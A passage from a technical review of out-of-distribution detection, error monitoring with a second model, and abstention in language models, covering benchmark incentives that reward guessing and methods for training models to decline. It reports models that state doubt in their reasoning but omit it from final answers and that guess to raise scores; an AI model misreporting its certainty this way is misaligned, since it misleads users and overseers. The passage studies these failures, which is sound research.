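Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, argue that an OOD flag needs the probability that an input came from outside the training distribution, and that none of these scores measures it. Scores based on logits measure whether the model is unsure which known label to give, and scores based on features measure whether the features are unusual. Both can differ widely from that probability because training rewards a classifier only for telling its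 own classes apart.

The researchers trained a network on small photographs of airplanes, cats and trucks, which it classified with 95% accuracy, and then showed it dogs. The network had not needed to learn any feature that separates dogs from cats, and the dogs' features fell almost entirely among the cats'. The Mahalanobis score separated dogs from the training classes with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Another network, trained only on cars and trucks, labelled dogs "truck" with about the same confidence as real trucks.

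Familiar inputs can also trigger false alarms. Many photographs in ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 classes, show objects from several classes at once, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. Li and colleagues used uncertainty scores to separate these photographs from ones of objects outside the 1,000 classes, and the AUROC was only about 0.6, where 0.5 is chance. The scores did no better than chance when the outside images were pictures of striped textures.

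Larger tests gave similar results. The researchers tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three collections of unfamiliar pictures, with the threshold set to pass 95% of familiar images. On average, MSP passed 66.5% of the unfamiliar pictures, and energy, entropy and the largest logit each passed more than 60%. The largest model, pre-trained on internet-scale data, did better. With MSP it passed 56% of the photographs of unknown objects and 48% of the textures, and with the largest logit it passed 45% and 34%. These rates are high partly because of the threshold, since a user who accepted more false alarms would miss fewer unfamiliar inputs.

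A detector might miss an unfamiliar picture because the features lack the necessary information or because the score doesn't reflect it. To separate these explanations, Li and colleagues trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on labelled features of both familiar and unfamiliar images. A real detector doesn't have the unfamiliar examples in advance. They treat the gap between the oracle's AUROC and 1 as irreducible error.

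When the Mahalanobis score used only the feature directions that best separated the two collections, its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. For vision transformers, a common type of image network, this closed nearly all of the gap to the oracle. But the directions that worked best for photographs of unknown objects made the score worse at detecting textures and wildlife photographs. An engineer would have to choose the directions before knowing which kind of picture would arrive.

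The oracle's remaining error may not be irreducible, because the oracle is a linear classifier and a curved boundary might separate features that a flat one cannot. Only inputs with identical features are inseparable, as the previous section showed. The evidence that detectors fail to use available information is firmer. In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found the same pattern in a different signal, the change in a network's features when parts of it are switched off. Across 19 settings, a linear classifier trained on labelled examples separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs with AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no detector that lacked such examples matched it. In the hardest setting, which used newsgroup posts about Mac hardware, the classifier reached 0.882 and the detectors 0.51 to 0.60.

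### Attempted repairs

One remedy is outlier exposure, which adds a set of unfamiliar images to the training data and penalizes the network unless it spreads its probability evenly over the known classes for those images. Li and colleagues found that this improved detection of most collections with new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look very different from the photographs used as outliers. It also made the network worse at recognizing the known classes in altered pictures, cutting accuracy by more than 10%.

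Another option is to add an "anything else" class. The researchers trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but failed on hamsters and mice, which are closer to porcupines.

Li and colleagues argue against using disagreement within an ensemble to detect unfamiliar inputs. With unlimited familiar data, an ideal learner would become certain of its parameters, and the disagreement would vanish even on unfamiliar inputs. They tested this on a network whose last layer had a range of plausible weights instead of a single set. As they added training data, the network got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, and its performance approached that of an ordinary network.

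That argument is less convincing for ensembles of whole networks. Even unlimited familiar data may not determine how a network should treat inputs unlike any in training. In the cat-and-dog example, every dog is black and every cat is brown or white, so two networks could fit any amount of data perfectly and still disagree about a white dog. But they will disagree only if one of them learns to use noses. Colour is the easier feature to learn, and if every network relies on it, they will all label the white dog a cat.

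Detection improves only slowly as models get larger. For the largest of 12 models, the oracle's AUROC was still more than 5 percentage points below perfect on photographs of unknown objects, and the best ordinary detector did worse. Some of the apparent progress also comes from pre-training on similar pictures. Li and colleagues drew their photographs of unknown objects from a larger version of ImageNet, and models pre-trained on that version had much higher AUROCs than others of similar accuracy.

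A more direct approach is to model how likely each input is under the training distribution and flag the unlikely ones. But an accurate model of familiar data can still be a poor detector. In an example from Li and colleagues, familiar readings are centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The most accurate model of the familiar readings is also centred on 0, so it assigns −2 and 2 the same likelihood, and its AUROC is about 0.85. A badly wrong model centred far to the left would assign lower likelihoods to higher readings and reach an AUROC of 0.92. Choosing the better detector requires knowing on which side the unfamiliar readings lie.

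Researchers have responded to these failures by trying to choose detectors more carefully. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) measured how tightly a trained network's features cluster by class and how well the clusters line up with its last layer. They used only these measurements to predict a shortlist of suitable detectors for networks of a type not used to build the predictor. Compared with always using the strongest single detector, picking the best detector on the shortlist reduced the gap to the best available performance by 55% to 80%. This comparison favours the shortlist somewhat, since a user without unfamiliar data would not know which entry was best. A shortlist also cannot recover information that the features lack.

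A classifier's accuracy is a poor guide to how good its unfamiliar-input flag will be. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of one network architecture, trained in different ways. As accuracy increased, average detection performance first rose and then fell.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

A model can be right about unfamiliar inputs and wrong about familiar-looking ones, as the blood-test and hospital examples showed. *From Approximation to Emergence* notes that if a medical classifier abstained on every image from a new scanner, it could have excellent accuracy on the remaining images but poor coverage.

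*A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested how well OOD scores find errors by ImageNet classifiers. It used 77 test conditions, each a set of pictures that show known classes in unusual form, so every picture has a correct label the classifier could give. Of these conditions, 75 apply 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise and blur, at five strengths. The other two are ImageNet-R, a set of artistic renditions, and ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs chosen because classifiers mislabel them. For each of three networks, the table gives AUROCs for telling wrong answers from right ones, averaged over the 77 conditions. CANARY is Shin and Kim's own method.

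| Score | ViT-B/16 | ConvNeXt-B | EfficientNet-B4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.8537 | 0.8531 | 0.8318 |
| Energy | 0.7739 | 0.7601 | 0.6746 |
| Mahalanobis | 0.4231 | 0.8070 | 0.7756 |
| Nearest neighbour | 0.4939 | 0.5251 | 0.6837 |
| CANARY | 0.8545 | 0.8576 | 0.8406 |

Plain confidence beat all three OOD scores at catching errors on every network. On ViT-B/16 the Mahalanobis score fell below 0.5, which is worse than chance, because a random wrong answer was usually rated more familiar than a random right one. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that simple probability scores were best at finding misclassifications on both network types they tested.

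A deployed system may need to catch both errors and unfamiliar inputs. Li, Sha and colleagues (2026), in *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, propose using two scores with separate thresholds, so that the system answers only if an OOD score marks the input as familiar and the MSP is high enough. They tested this on a mixture of ImageNet pictures and unfamiliar ones, counting any answer to an unfamiliar picture as an error. Adding a Mahalanobis score to MSP cut the average selective risk over all levels of coverage from 9.8% to 7.7% when the unfamiliar pictures were very different from ImageNet, and from 24.1% to 22.6% when they were similar to it.

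These figures are optimistic because the calculation uses the test labels to pick the best pair of thresholds at each level of coverage, so adding a second score can never make the result worse. The researchers also ran a more realistic test, in which they set the thresholds using one collection of unfamiliar pictures and applied them to another, a set of handwritten digits. They measured performance with F1, which here runs from 0 to 100 and is higher when a system answers many familiar inputs correctly and accepts few wrong answers. Using two scores gave an F1 of 26.0, compared with 24.9 for the better single score. Thresholds chosen with the test labels would have given the pair 31.9, so setting them on the wrong kind of shift lowered F1 by 5.9 points, while adding the second score raised it by only 1.1.

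### Adding feature distance to confidence

CANARY starts from the observation that MSP reduces all of a network's features to one number. ViT-B/16 has 768 features, so it represents each picture as a point in 768-dimensional space. At that point, MSP changes fastest in one direction, its gradient, and small moves in the 767 perpendicular directions leave it unchanged to a first approximation. This holds only locally, because larger moves can change MSP and the gradient's direction differs between pictures.

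The count of 767 does not show that MSP misses anything useful, because any smooth score that produces a single number, including CANARY's, has the same property. Shin and Kim present it only as a necessary condition, since a score that adds to MSP must respond to directions that MSP does not respond to. They then tested which of these directions help. Distances computed from all the features added little, because they mostly measure how well the classes separate, which MSP already reflects.

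Before measuring distance, CANARY finds the 512 directions in which the features of correctly classified training images vary most, and removes them. For ViT-B/16, this leaves a residual of 256 dimensions. When the network labels a new picture "cat", CANARY compares the picture's residual with those of correctly classified training cats and records the distance to the 100th nearest. A large distance means that the picture differs from the usual cats in ways that had little to do with the choice of label.

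The method then converts this distance and the MSP to a common scale. Let s_r be the share of correctly classified validation images with a larger distance than the new picture, and let s_m be the corresponding figure for MSP, so that low values of either are suspicious. The combined score is

S(x) = w ln s_m(x) + (1 − w) ln s_r(x)

where the researchers choose the weight w on ordinary validation images, without any shifted data. For the five main networks it ranged from 0.70 to 0.95. Suppose a picture has an unremarkable s_m of 0.60 but an s_r of 0.02. With w at 0.70, the combined score is what a picture with both values at 0.22 would get, which is a clear warning. With w at 0.95, the equivalent value is 0.51, and the odd residual hardly matters.

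The tests compared CANARY with MSP on five networks under 77 conditions, for a total of 385 comparisons. CANARY matched or beat MSP in 382 of them on the main measure, which is how far the average selective risk exceeds that of a perfect ranking. On AUROC it did so in 379, and its worst loss was 0.0002. None of the other 18 scores tested was as consistent.

The gains were small, however. Average AUROC rose by 0.0008 on ViT-B/16 and by 0.0088 on EfficientNet-B4, where MSP was weakest. Average selective risk fell by 0.04 and 0.95 percentage points, respectively. The largest improvement came on artistic renditions with EfficientNet-B4, where AUROC rose from 0.813 to 0.841. The comparisons also have limited variety, because 375 of the 385 use artificial corruptions.

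Of the test conditions, ImageNet-A is the most like a collection of blind spots. On its photographs, MSP with ResNet-50 had an AUROC of 0.554, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, and CANARY raised it to 0.556. With ViT-B/16, the score rose from 0.684 to 0.687. Shin and Kim acknowledge that their method cannot catch a confident error if the picture's features are typical of the wrong class. A network that recognizes dogs only by their colour would probably make such errors, since a white dog could have the features of an ordinary white cat.

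CANARY shows that a network's features can hold information about its errors that is missing from its confidence, and that a detector can use some of this information without having seen any shifted data. The objection of Li and colleagues might suggest that less is possible, but it concerns pictures that belong to none of the known classes, and CANARY's main tests include no such pictures.

### Checking one model against another

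If the first model's features lack the information needed to recognize an error, a second model might supply it. In *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction*, Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch (2026) applied this idea to YOLOv8, a network that draws boxes around objects in pictures, to get a warning whenever it missed a person. When YOLOv8 misses a person, it produces no box and no confidence score, so MSP has nothing to measure.

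Their monitor compares YOLOv8's internal features with those of DINO, a general-purpose image model that learned from unlabelled pictures. A small network converts the two sets of features into vectors a and b, each with 64 numbers, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

s(x) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The researchers trained this network on photographs labelled by whether YOLOv8 had found everyone in them. It learned to produce small angles when YOLOv8 had found everyone and large angles when YOLOv8 had missed someone. The researchers expected unfamiliar pictures to produce large angles automatically, because two random vectors of 64 numbers each are nearly always close to perpendicular. But a trained network's outputs on an unfamiliar picture are not random, so a large angle is not guaranteed.

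The monitor worked well on ordinary photographs. Without it, YOLOv8 found 64.3% of the people. With a threshold that rejected 5% of the photographs where YOLOv8 had found everyone, YOLOv8 found 84.5% of the people in the photographs that the monitor accepted. OOD scores computed from YOLOv8's features hardly helped, at 65.1% to 65.5%, but they did not use labelled failures. An ordinary classifier that used the same labels and both models' features is a fairer comparison, and it reached 83.7%. DINO's features alone gave 69.1%. Most of the benefit therefore came from combining two models and training on known failures, and measuring the angle added little.

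The monitor was much less effective on unfamiliar styles of picture. Zimmermann and colleagues kept the same threshold and tested it on cartoons, sketches, paintings, handmade objects, tattoos and bad weather. With the monitor, the share of people that YOLOv8 found rose on average from 29.1% to 34.2%. In bad weather it rose from 66.1% to 71.4%. Among the tattoo pictures that the monitor accepted, YOLOv8 still missed 88% of the people. The paper's conclusion gives 85% for both ordinary photographs and new styles, but its results contradict this.

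Some of this failure comes from the threshold. The monitor still ranked pictures usefully across the six styles, with an average AUROC of 0.803 for telling safe pictures from unsafe ones, against 0.689 for the best OOD score. But its threshold for a small angle was learned from ordinary photographs, and it let through too many unsafe pictures in other styles.

A second model is most useful when it makes different mistakes. Researchers measure overlap with error consistency, or κ, which *LAION-C* (2025) describes. It compares how often two readers are both right or both wrong with how often this would happen by chance:

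κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two readers each make 20 mistakes in 100 yes-or-no diagnoses. If their mistakes are independent, they are both wrong about 4 times, so the second reader disagrees with 16 of the first reader's 20 mistakes. Chance agreement is 68%. At a κ of 0.15, the second reader catches about 14 of the mistakes, and at 0.45 about 9. If the readers always err together, the second reader catches none. Half of the disagreements are also false alarms, because two equally accurate readers are wrong equally often when they disagree.

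*LAION-C* found a range of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and image models. *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (2026), which used distorted pictures, found that people's errors resemble one another more than they resemble those of almost any model. A person may therefore be a good check on a model even if they are no more accurate than a second model.

Models tend to share errors. In *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025), all the image classifiers tested on one set of photographs had positively correlated errors, and the correlation between two neural networks was strong. Errors in large pre-trained models also carried over into models adapted from them, so two products built on the same pre-trained model may fail on the same inputs. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two language models were more likely to give the same wrong answer if they came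 from the same company or had the same architecture. More accurate models also agreed more often when wrong, so checking one model against another could become less useful as models improve.

Models built from different components can still make the same errors. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples in which three separately trained models that answer questions about pictures made the same confident mistake, despite using different vision networks. Because these examples were selected, they show that shared errors occur but not how common they are.

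Asking the same model again is an even less independent check. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.5, three times each on following a path through a picture and listing its eight colours in order. When two runs of a model both failed on a picture, they gave the same wrong sequence 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model, although very many wrong sequences were possible. Repeating a question can reveal unstable answers but will usually miss errors that the model makes consistently.

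### What chosen shifts leave out

All these tests depend on someone choosing the unfamiliar pictures, and that person can mistakenly include familiar ones. Balachandran measured an AUROC of 0.326 for a detector that was supposed to flag memos in a collection of scanned documents. But the classifier had trained on memos, and the detector's reference set of familiar documents included them, so treating them as familiar was correct. After Balachandran removed memos from both and retrained the classifier, the same detector reached 0.911. A check of 24 standard pairs of collections found no other clear case of this mistake, though some widely used test sets for ImageNet have a related fault. Balachandran cites Bitterwolf and colleagues (2023), who found that in some of these test sets, more than half of the supposedly unfamiliar images showed objects from the known classes.

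Standard benchmarks also favour classifiers trained on varied pictures. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) reports that detectors which do well on these benchmarks perform worse when all the training data come from one narrow domain, such as medical scans or industrial inspection. A missed warning in those settings could have serious consequences.

A high AUROC also doesn't show that a detector can distinguish between kinds of unfamiliar image. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) tested detectors on several kinds, including butterflies and flipped versions of known objects. The detectors separated each kind from the training data, but the scores for different kinds overlapped heavily. A user who saw only the score often could not tell whether the image showed a known object in an unusual position, which the classifier might still label correctly, or something for which the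 classifier had no correct label.

The more serious gap is that OOD tests leave out errors on pictures that resemble the training data, like those in the invented hospital example, because researchers build the tests with pictures from a visibly different source. To find out whether a warning catches such errors, the second hospital would need correct diagnoses for some of its own films, and with those it could measure the model's error rate directly.

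## Tests of abstention in language models

A language model can abstain by replying "I don't know", but it is hard to get it to do so at the right times. Some questions can't be answered as posed. In an example from *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), a user whose dog has been prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kilogram asks how much to give, without mentioning the dog's weight. A model can recognize from the question alone that information is missing.

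Other questions have a known answer, but the model gets it wrong. Nothing in their wording signals that the model is likely to fail, so it can decline these questions while answering the rest only if it can detect its own errors. A model that reliably declines unanswerable questions may therefore still give wrong answers to ordinary ones with full confidence.

### Ways to obtain an abstention

The simplest way to get a model to abstain is to instruct it to in the prompt. In *Hallucination as output-boundary misclassification* (2026), an instruction to abstain when evidence was missing stopped GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini from answering any question they should have declined. GPT-3.5-turbo still answered such questions 6% of the time. The instruction also led the two newer models to decline about 10% of the answerable questions. The models could follow the instruction by noticing that the prompt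 lacked evidence, without judging whether their own answers were right.

A second method withholds an answer when the model's confidence falls below a threshold. A language model writes its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each a probability. A program can combine these probabilities into a confidence score. It can also ask the model to state its confidence as a number, or ask whether the answer is true and use the probability of the token "True", a score researchers call P(True).

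Agreement across repeated samples is a third basis for abstaining. Because a model usually picks each token partly at random, it can give different answers to the same question. Semantic entropy measures how much the meanings of those answers vary. Suppose a program asks a model ten times for the capital of Australia. Some replies are just "Canberra" and others are full sentences, so the program first groups replies that mean the same thing. It puts two replies in one group if a language-comparison model judges that each implies the other. Say this gives five replies for Canberra, four for Sydney and one for Melbourne. With p(C) as the share of replies in group C, the semantic entropy is

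SE = −Σ p(C) log₂ p(C)

which here is 1.36 bits. Some versions weight replies by their probability instead of counting them. The program abstains if the entropy is above a threshold. Grouping matters because ten differently worded replies that all named Canberra would otherwise have an entropy of 3.32 bits, the highest possible for ten replies. After grouping, their entropy is zero.

Ten replies that all name Sydney also have a semantic entropy of zero. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) notes that semantic entropy targets arbitrary errors, which tend to change from one sample to the next. For example, in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, although his birthday is in autumn. Checking whether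 the answers agreed would catch that error.

The remaining method is to train the model to decline, which requires a reward for doing so.

### Why guessing pays

Developers choose models and training methods partly by benchmark scores, and Kalai and colleagues argue that most benchmarks reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know".

Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L points. A model whose answer has probability p of being right can expect to score

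p − (1 − p)L

if it gives that answer. This is above zero only when p is greater than L/(1 + L). To make answering pay only above a chosen confidence t, an examiner therefore sets

L = t/(1 − t)

A threshold of 0.5 requires a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 requires 3 and 0.9 requires 9. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining.

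For example, suppose a model is certain to get 60 of 100 questions right and has a 10% chance on each of the others. If it guesses on the other 40, it can expect 64 right answers and 36 wrong ones. If it declines them, it gets 60 right and none wrong, but ranks lower on accuracy. If each right answer earned 1 point and each wrong answer lost 3, the model could expect to score −44 by guessing and would score 60 by declining.

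OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older model, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model was slightly more accurate but made nearly three times as many errors. When the newer model did answer, it was still wrong more than half the time.

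Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the question, so that a model can adjust its caution. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 4,326 SimpleQA questions. The models abstained more as the penalty rose. But at penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four had negative scores, so they would have scored higher by declining every question. A negative score at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than 75% of the answers given were right.

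Better scoring can change how a model acts on its uncertainty, but a model that is 97% confident in a wrong answer will still give that answer at any confidence threshold below 97%.

### Questions without an answer

Kirichenko and colleagues released AbstentionBench in June 2025. It combines 20 datasets, with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions as well as answerable ones. Some of the unanswerable questions have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on opinion. Others concern facts that have changed since the model's training, omit a necessary detail or leave the user's intention unclear. To make some of the unanswerable maths and science problems, the researchers deleted everything before the final question. A small language model classified each reply as an abstention or not, with 88% accuracy on a human-labelled sample.

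In a test of 20 models, the share of unanswerable questions that models declined to answer ranged from nearly all on one dataset of known unknowns to almost none on a medical dataset. Model size made little difference, as Llama models with 8 billion to 405 billion parameters performed about equally well.

Training models to reason at length made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were made from, and found that abstention was 24% lower on average. That figure comes from only two pairs of models, both from early 2025 or before. When they let one reasoning model write more before answering, it solved more problems but did not abstain more, and on one dataset it abstained less. The reasoning models often expressed doubt in their written reasoning but left it out of the final answer. In a separate family of models, abstention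 fell after a training stage that rewarded verifiably correct answers, which fits the argument about incentives. A prompt describing when to abstain helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2025) examined whether reasoning models that answer flawed problems have first detected the flaw. It tested five open models on maths problems that other researchers had made unsolvable, for instance by deleting a key fact. One problem uses an undefined operation, written ⊗. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if information was missing, but they did so on only 17% to 54% of the problems. In other cases they invented the missing fact or repeated the same reasoning until they reached the length limit.

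The models' activations contained information that their answers did not reflect. By the end of the reasoning, a probe could usually tell solvable from unsolvable problems with more than 80% accuracy. When the researchers interrupted models that were reasoning in circles and asked for an immediate answer, the models replied "I don't know" at least once in more than half of the cases. The researchers then built a system that monitors the activations and prompts the model to abstain when the activations indicate a flaw. This raised abstention to between 61% and 78%, while accuracy on solvable problems fell by at most 2.5 percentage points.

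The probe was trained on pairs of solvable and unsolvable problems from one collection, so it may have partly detected traces of the editing. The higher abstention rates are stronger evidence that the information is useful. Liu and colleagues also found that models could often explain why a problem was unsolvable, but this is weaker evidence because the request stated that it was unsolvable.

The wording of a question can also determine whether a model signals a problem it has detected. *PhantomBench* (2026) tested six models on terms and entities that do not exist. The models invented a meaning 33.4% of the time when asked what one of these meant, but erred only 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. Hallucination rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3. Models that more often declined questions about invented terms also tended to decline more questions about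 real ones.

*When Confidence Fails* (2026) tested models on medical multiple-choice questions that looked ordinary but were unanswerable because the correct option had been removed. Models could choose "insufficient information" instead. GPT-4o did so in 38.2% of cases, the highest rate of any model tested, while GPT-5 chose a wrong option in 80.8%. A model can notice that the correct option is missing only if it knows enough to reject all the others. A model that confidently holds a wrong belief may choose an option that matches it rather than abstain.

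### Training a model to decline

*Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. A right answer earned 1, a wrong answer 0, and declining an amount c between them. A model maximizes this reward by answering only when its chance of being right is above c, so c has the same role as the threshold t.

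In practice, standard training on this reward often failed. If a model declines nearly every time, nearly all its attempts earn c, and training has little contrast from which to learn. With c at 0.4, one small model ended up declining every training problem. Arora and colleagues therefore trained models to maximize a different quantity:

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E)

Here p_S is the probability of a right answer and p_E is the probability of a wrong one. The logarithm gives an increase in p_S from 1% to 2% the same value as an increase from 40% to 80%, so rare successes still influence training.

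This quantity favours slightly different behaviour from the original reward. Suppose a model has almost no chance of solving a problem and can choose only how often to attempt it. With c at 0.8, the original reward is highest if the model always declines, but the new quantity is highest if the model attempts the problem about 20% of the time.

The researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on maths problems, using several values of c and pairing each with a phrase in the prompt that called for more or less caution. They tested it on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. Between the boldest setting and the most cautious, wrong answers fell from 79.1% of problems to 8.9%, while right answers fell by only 3.1 percentage points. If the model attempted every problem in the boldest setting, as its prompt instructed, it got about 21% right in that setting and 18% in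 the most cautious one. On that assumption, it answered about 27% of the problems in the most cautious setting and got a third of those wrong.

Some of this caution carried over to other subjects. On AbstentionBench, the model scored an F1 of 0.677 in its most cautious setting, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen chat model of the same size. F1 combines the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains with the share of its abstentions that are warranted.

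Arora and colleagues also trained models to play Minesweeper, where the fallback was to survive without finishing the puzzle. A model that earned a reward of 0.5 for this fallback hit a mine in 6.0% of games, compared with 17.0% for a model that earned nothing for it. The rewarded model also completed more puzzles, 77.4% compared with 67.4%. The researchers suggest that learning to play safely kept the model in positions where it could still win.

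This training gives a model information it lacks, because the grader has the right answers. In principle, it can teach a model to decline a kind of question that it used to answer confidently but wrongly. But this can work only if the training set includes such questions and the model's features distinguish them from questions it answers correctly.

### Errors that repeat

In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied the errors that agreement checks miss. They call a wrong answer a self-consistent error if it is the model's most likely answer and 15 random samples all have the same meaning as it. They tested how well several methods distinguish right answers from these errors, and from errors that varied between samples. The table shows the range of AUROCs across four models and two sets of questions, one on science and one on trivia.

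| Score | Errors that vary | Errors that repeat |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(True) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Semantic entropy was the best of these scores on errors that varied and the worst on errors that repeated. Much of this decline follows from how repeated errors are defined. When all the samples agree, entropy is at its minimum, so no right answer can score lower. Token probability has a similar problem because an answer that a model gives 16 times in a row usually has a high probability. The definition affects P(True) less directly, and P(True) kept some ability to identify repeated errors, though not enough for a dependable warning.

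Larger models do not solve this problem. Tan and colleagues compared nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. As size increased, errors that varied became much less common, while repeated errors stayed about as common or increased slightly. Suppose a small model makes 30 varying errors and 10 repeated ones in 100 answers, and a larger model makes 10 of each. The larger model is more accurate, but an agreement check will miss half of its errors, compared with a quarter of the smaller model's.

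Repeated errors often differ between models. Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one. Probes detected repeated errors better than the scores in the table did, and adding a probe on a second model improved detection further.

The 2026 study by Kalai and colleagues suggests how many errors pass an agreement check in stronger models. Each model answered every SimpleQA question twice and then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. The paper reports scores with no penalty for wrong answers and with a 1-point penalty, so the difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers.

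| Model | Right, without check | Wrong, without check | Right, with check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check cut wrong answers by about two thirds for three of the models but by only a third for Claude Opus 4.5. Without the check, that model had already declined about a third of the questions, possibly including many on which its answers would have varied. Some of the remaining errors may not be self-consistent in Tan and colleagues' sense, since two wrong answers can match by luck and a model can misjudge whether answers agree. More samples would probably catch some of these errors, but would also require more computation and discard more right answers.

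A model can also be confidently wrong on a question it answers correctly in another context. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* took questions that a model had answered correctly six times out of six, placed each in a longer prompt, such as a child's request for help with a school project, and looked for wrong answers. In 10% to 40% of these errors, the model's certainty exceeded the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Confident errors appeared with three measures of certainty, including semantic entropy.

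Training a model to follow instructions appeared to make the problem worse. About 20% of the errors by one Mistral model had a certainty of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the errors by its instruction-trained version had a certainty of at least 0.9. The first model's confident errors were also partly consistent across prompts. When the researchers asked it trivia questions using two different prompts, the two sets of confident errors had an overlap of 28%, compared with 5% for randomly chosen errors.

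One of the two prompts is a questionable test because a wrong answer could be a faithful continuation of its story, in which a student needs only a passing mark and guessing is better than leaving a blank. The other prompt, the child's request, does not have this flaw, and it also produced confident errors.

These errors suggest checking the model by varying the wording instead of repeating the same prompt. The model had answered the plain question correctly, so an outsider who asked it both ways would see a contradiction. This check would not expose a false belief that the model expresses however the question is worded.

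### How often leading models answer wrongly

*AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a benchmark of factual recall from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, counts wrong answers separately from abstentions. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Its hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get right, including those it declined or answered only partly.

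In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, and a net score of 46, so it was wrong on 22% of the questions and declined or partly answered the other 10%. Its hallucination rate was therefore about 69%. Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score, 54, and a hallucination rate of 11%. These figures imply that it was right on about 59% of the questions and wrong on about 5%. Excluding partial answers, about 24% of Claude Fable 5.1's answers were wrong, compared with 7% of Gemini 4 Carbon's.

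Leading models have improved quickly on this measure. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the benchmark in November 2025, the best net scores were slightly above zero. The October 2026 version is harder for most models because it leaves out questions that had become too easy.

A low hallucination rate alone does not make a model useful. MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, had the lowest rate, 1%, on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard. A model that knows little can still achieve such a rate by declining almost every question it would get wrong. *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5-Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 each declined about half of its questions.

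Still, models with similar knowledge can differ greatly in how often they abstain. In the same test, Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B both gave acceptable descriptions for 38.8% of the subjects, but Llama gave false descriptions for 30.0% and Gemma for 58.7%. Llama declined to describe far more of the subjects it could not describe correctly.

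## Planted-fault tests of explanations that show which inputs mattered

When a model answers wrongly but should have abstained, an explanation of its answer may still reveal the fault. Image classifiers are usually explained with a heat map, and language models often with the reasoning text they write before answering. These explanations can help an outsider only if they reflect what the model actually used. To test this, researchers plant a fault in a model or a misleading hint in a prompt and check whether the explanation reveals it.

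### Ways to compute an explanation

Let F(x) be the score that a classifier gives one class for a picture x. The simplest heat map shows the size of the input gradient, |∂F/∂x_i|, which is how fast the score changes as pixel i changes. Gradients can differ a lot between nearly identical pictures, so a method called SmoothGrad adds random noise n_j to N copies of the picture and averages their gradients:

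M(x) = (1/N) Σ_j ∂F(x + n_j)/∂x

Guided backpropagation works back through the network's layers as an ordinary gradient calculation does, but drops negative values along the way.

A gradient can miss an input whose effect has levelled off. Integrated gradients adds up the gradients along a straight path from a baseline picture x̄, often all black, to the real one:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x̄_i) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x_i dα

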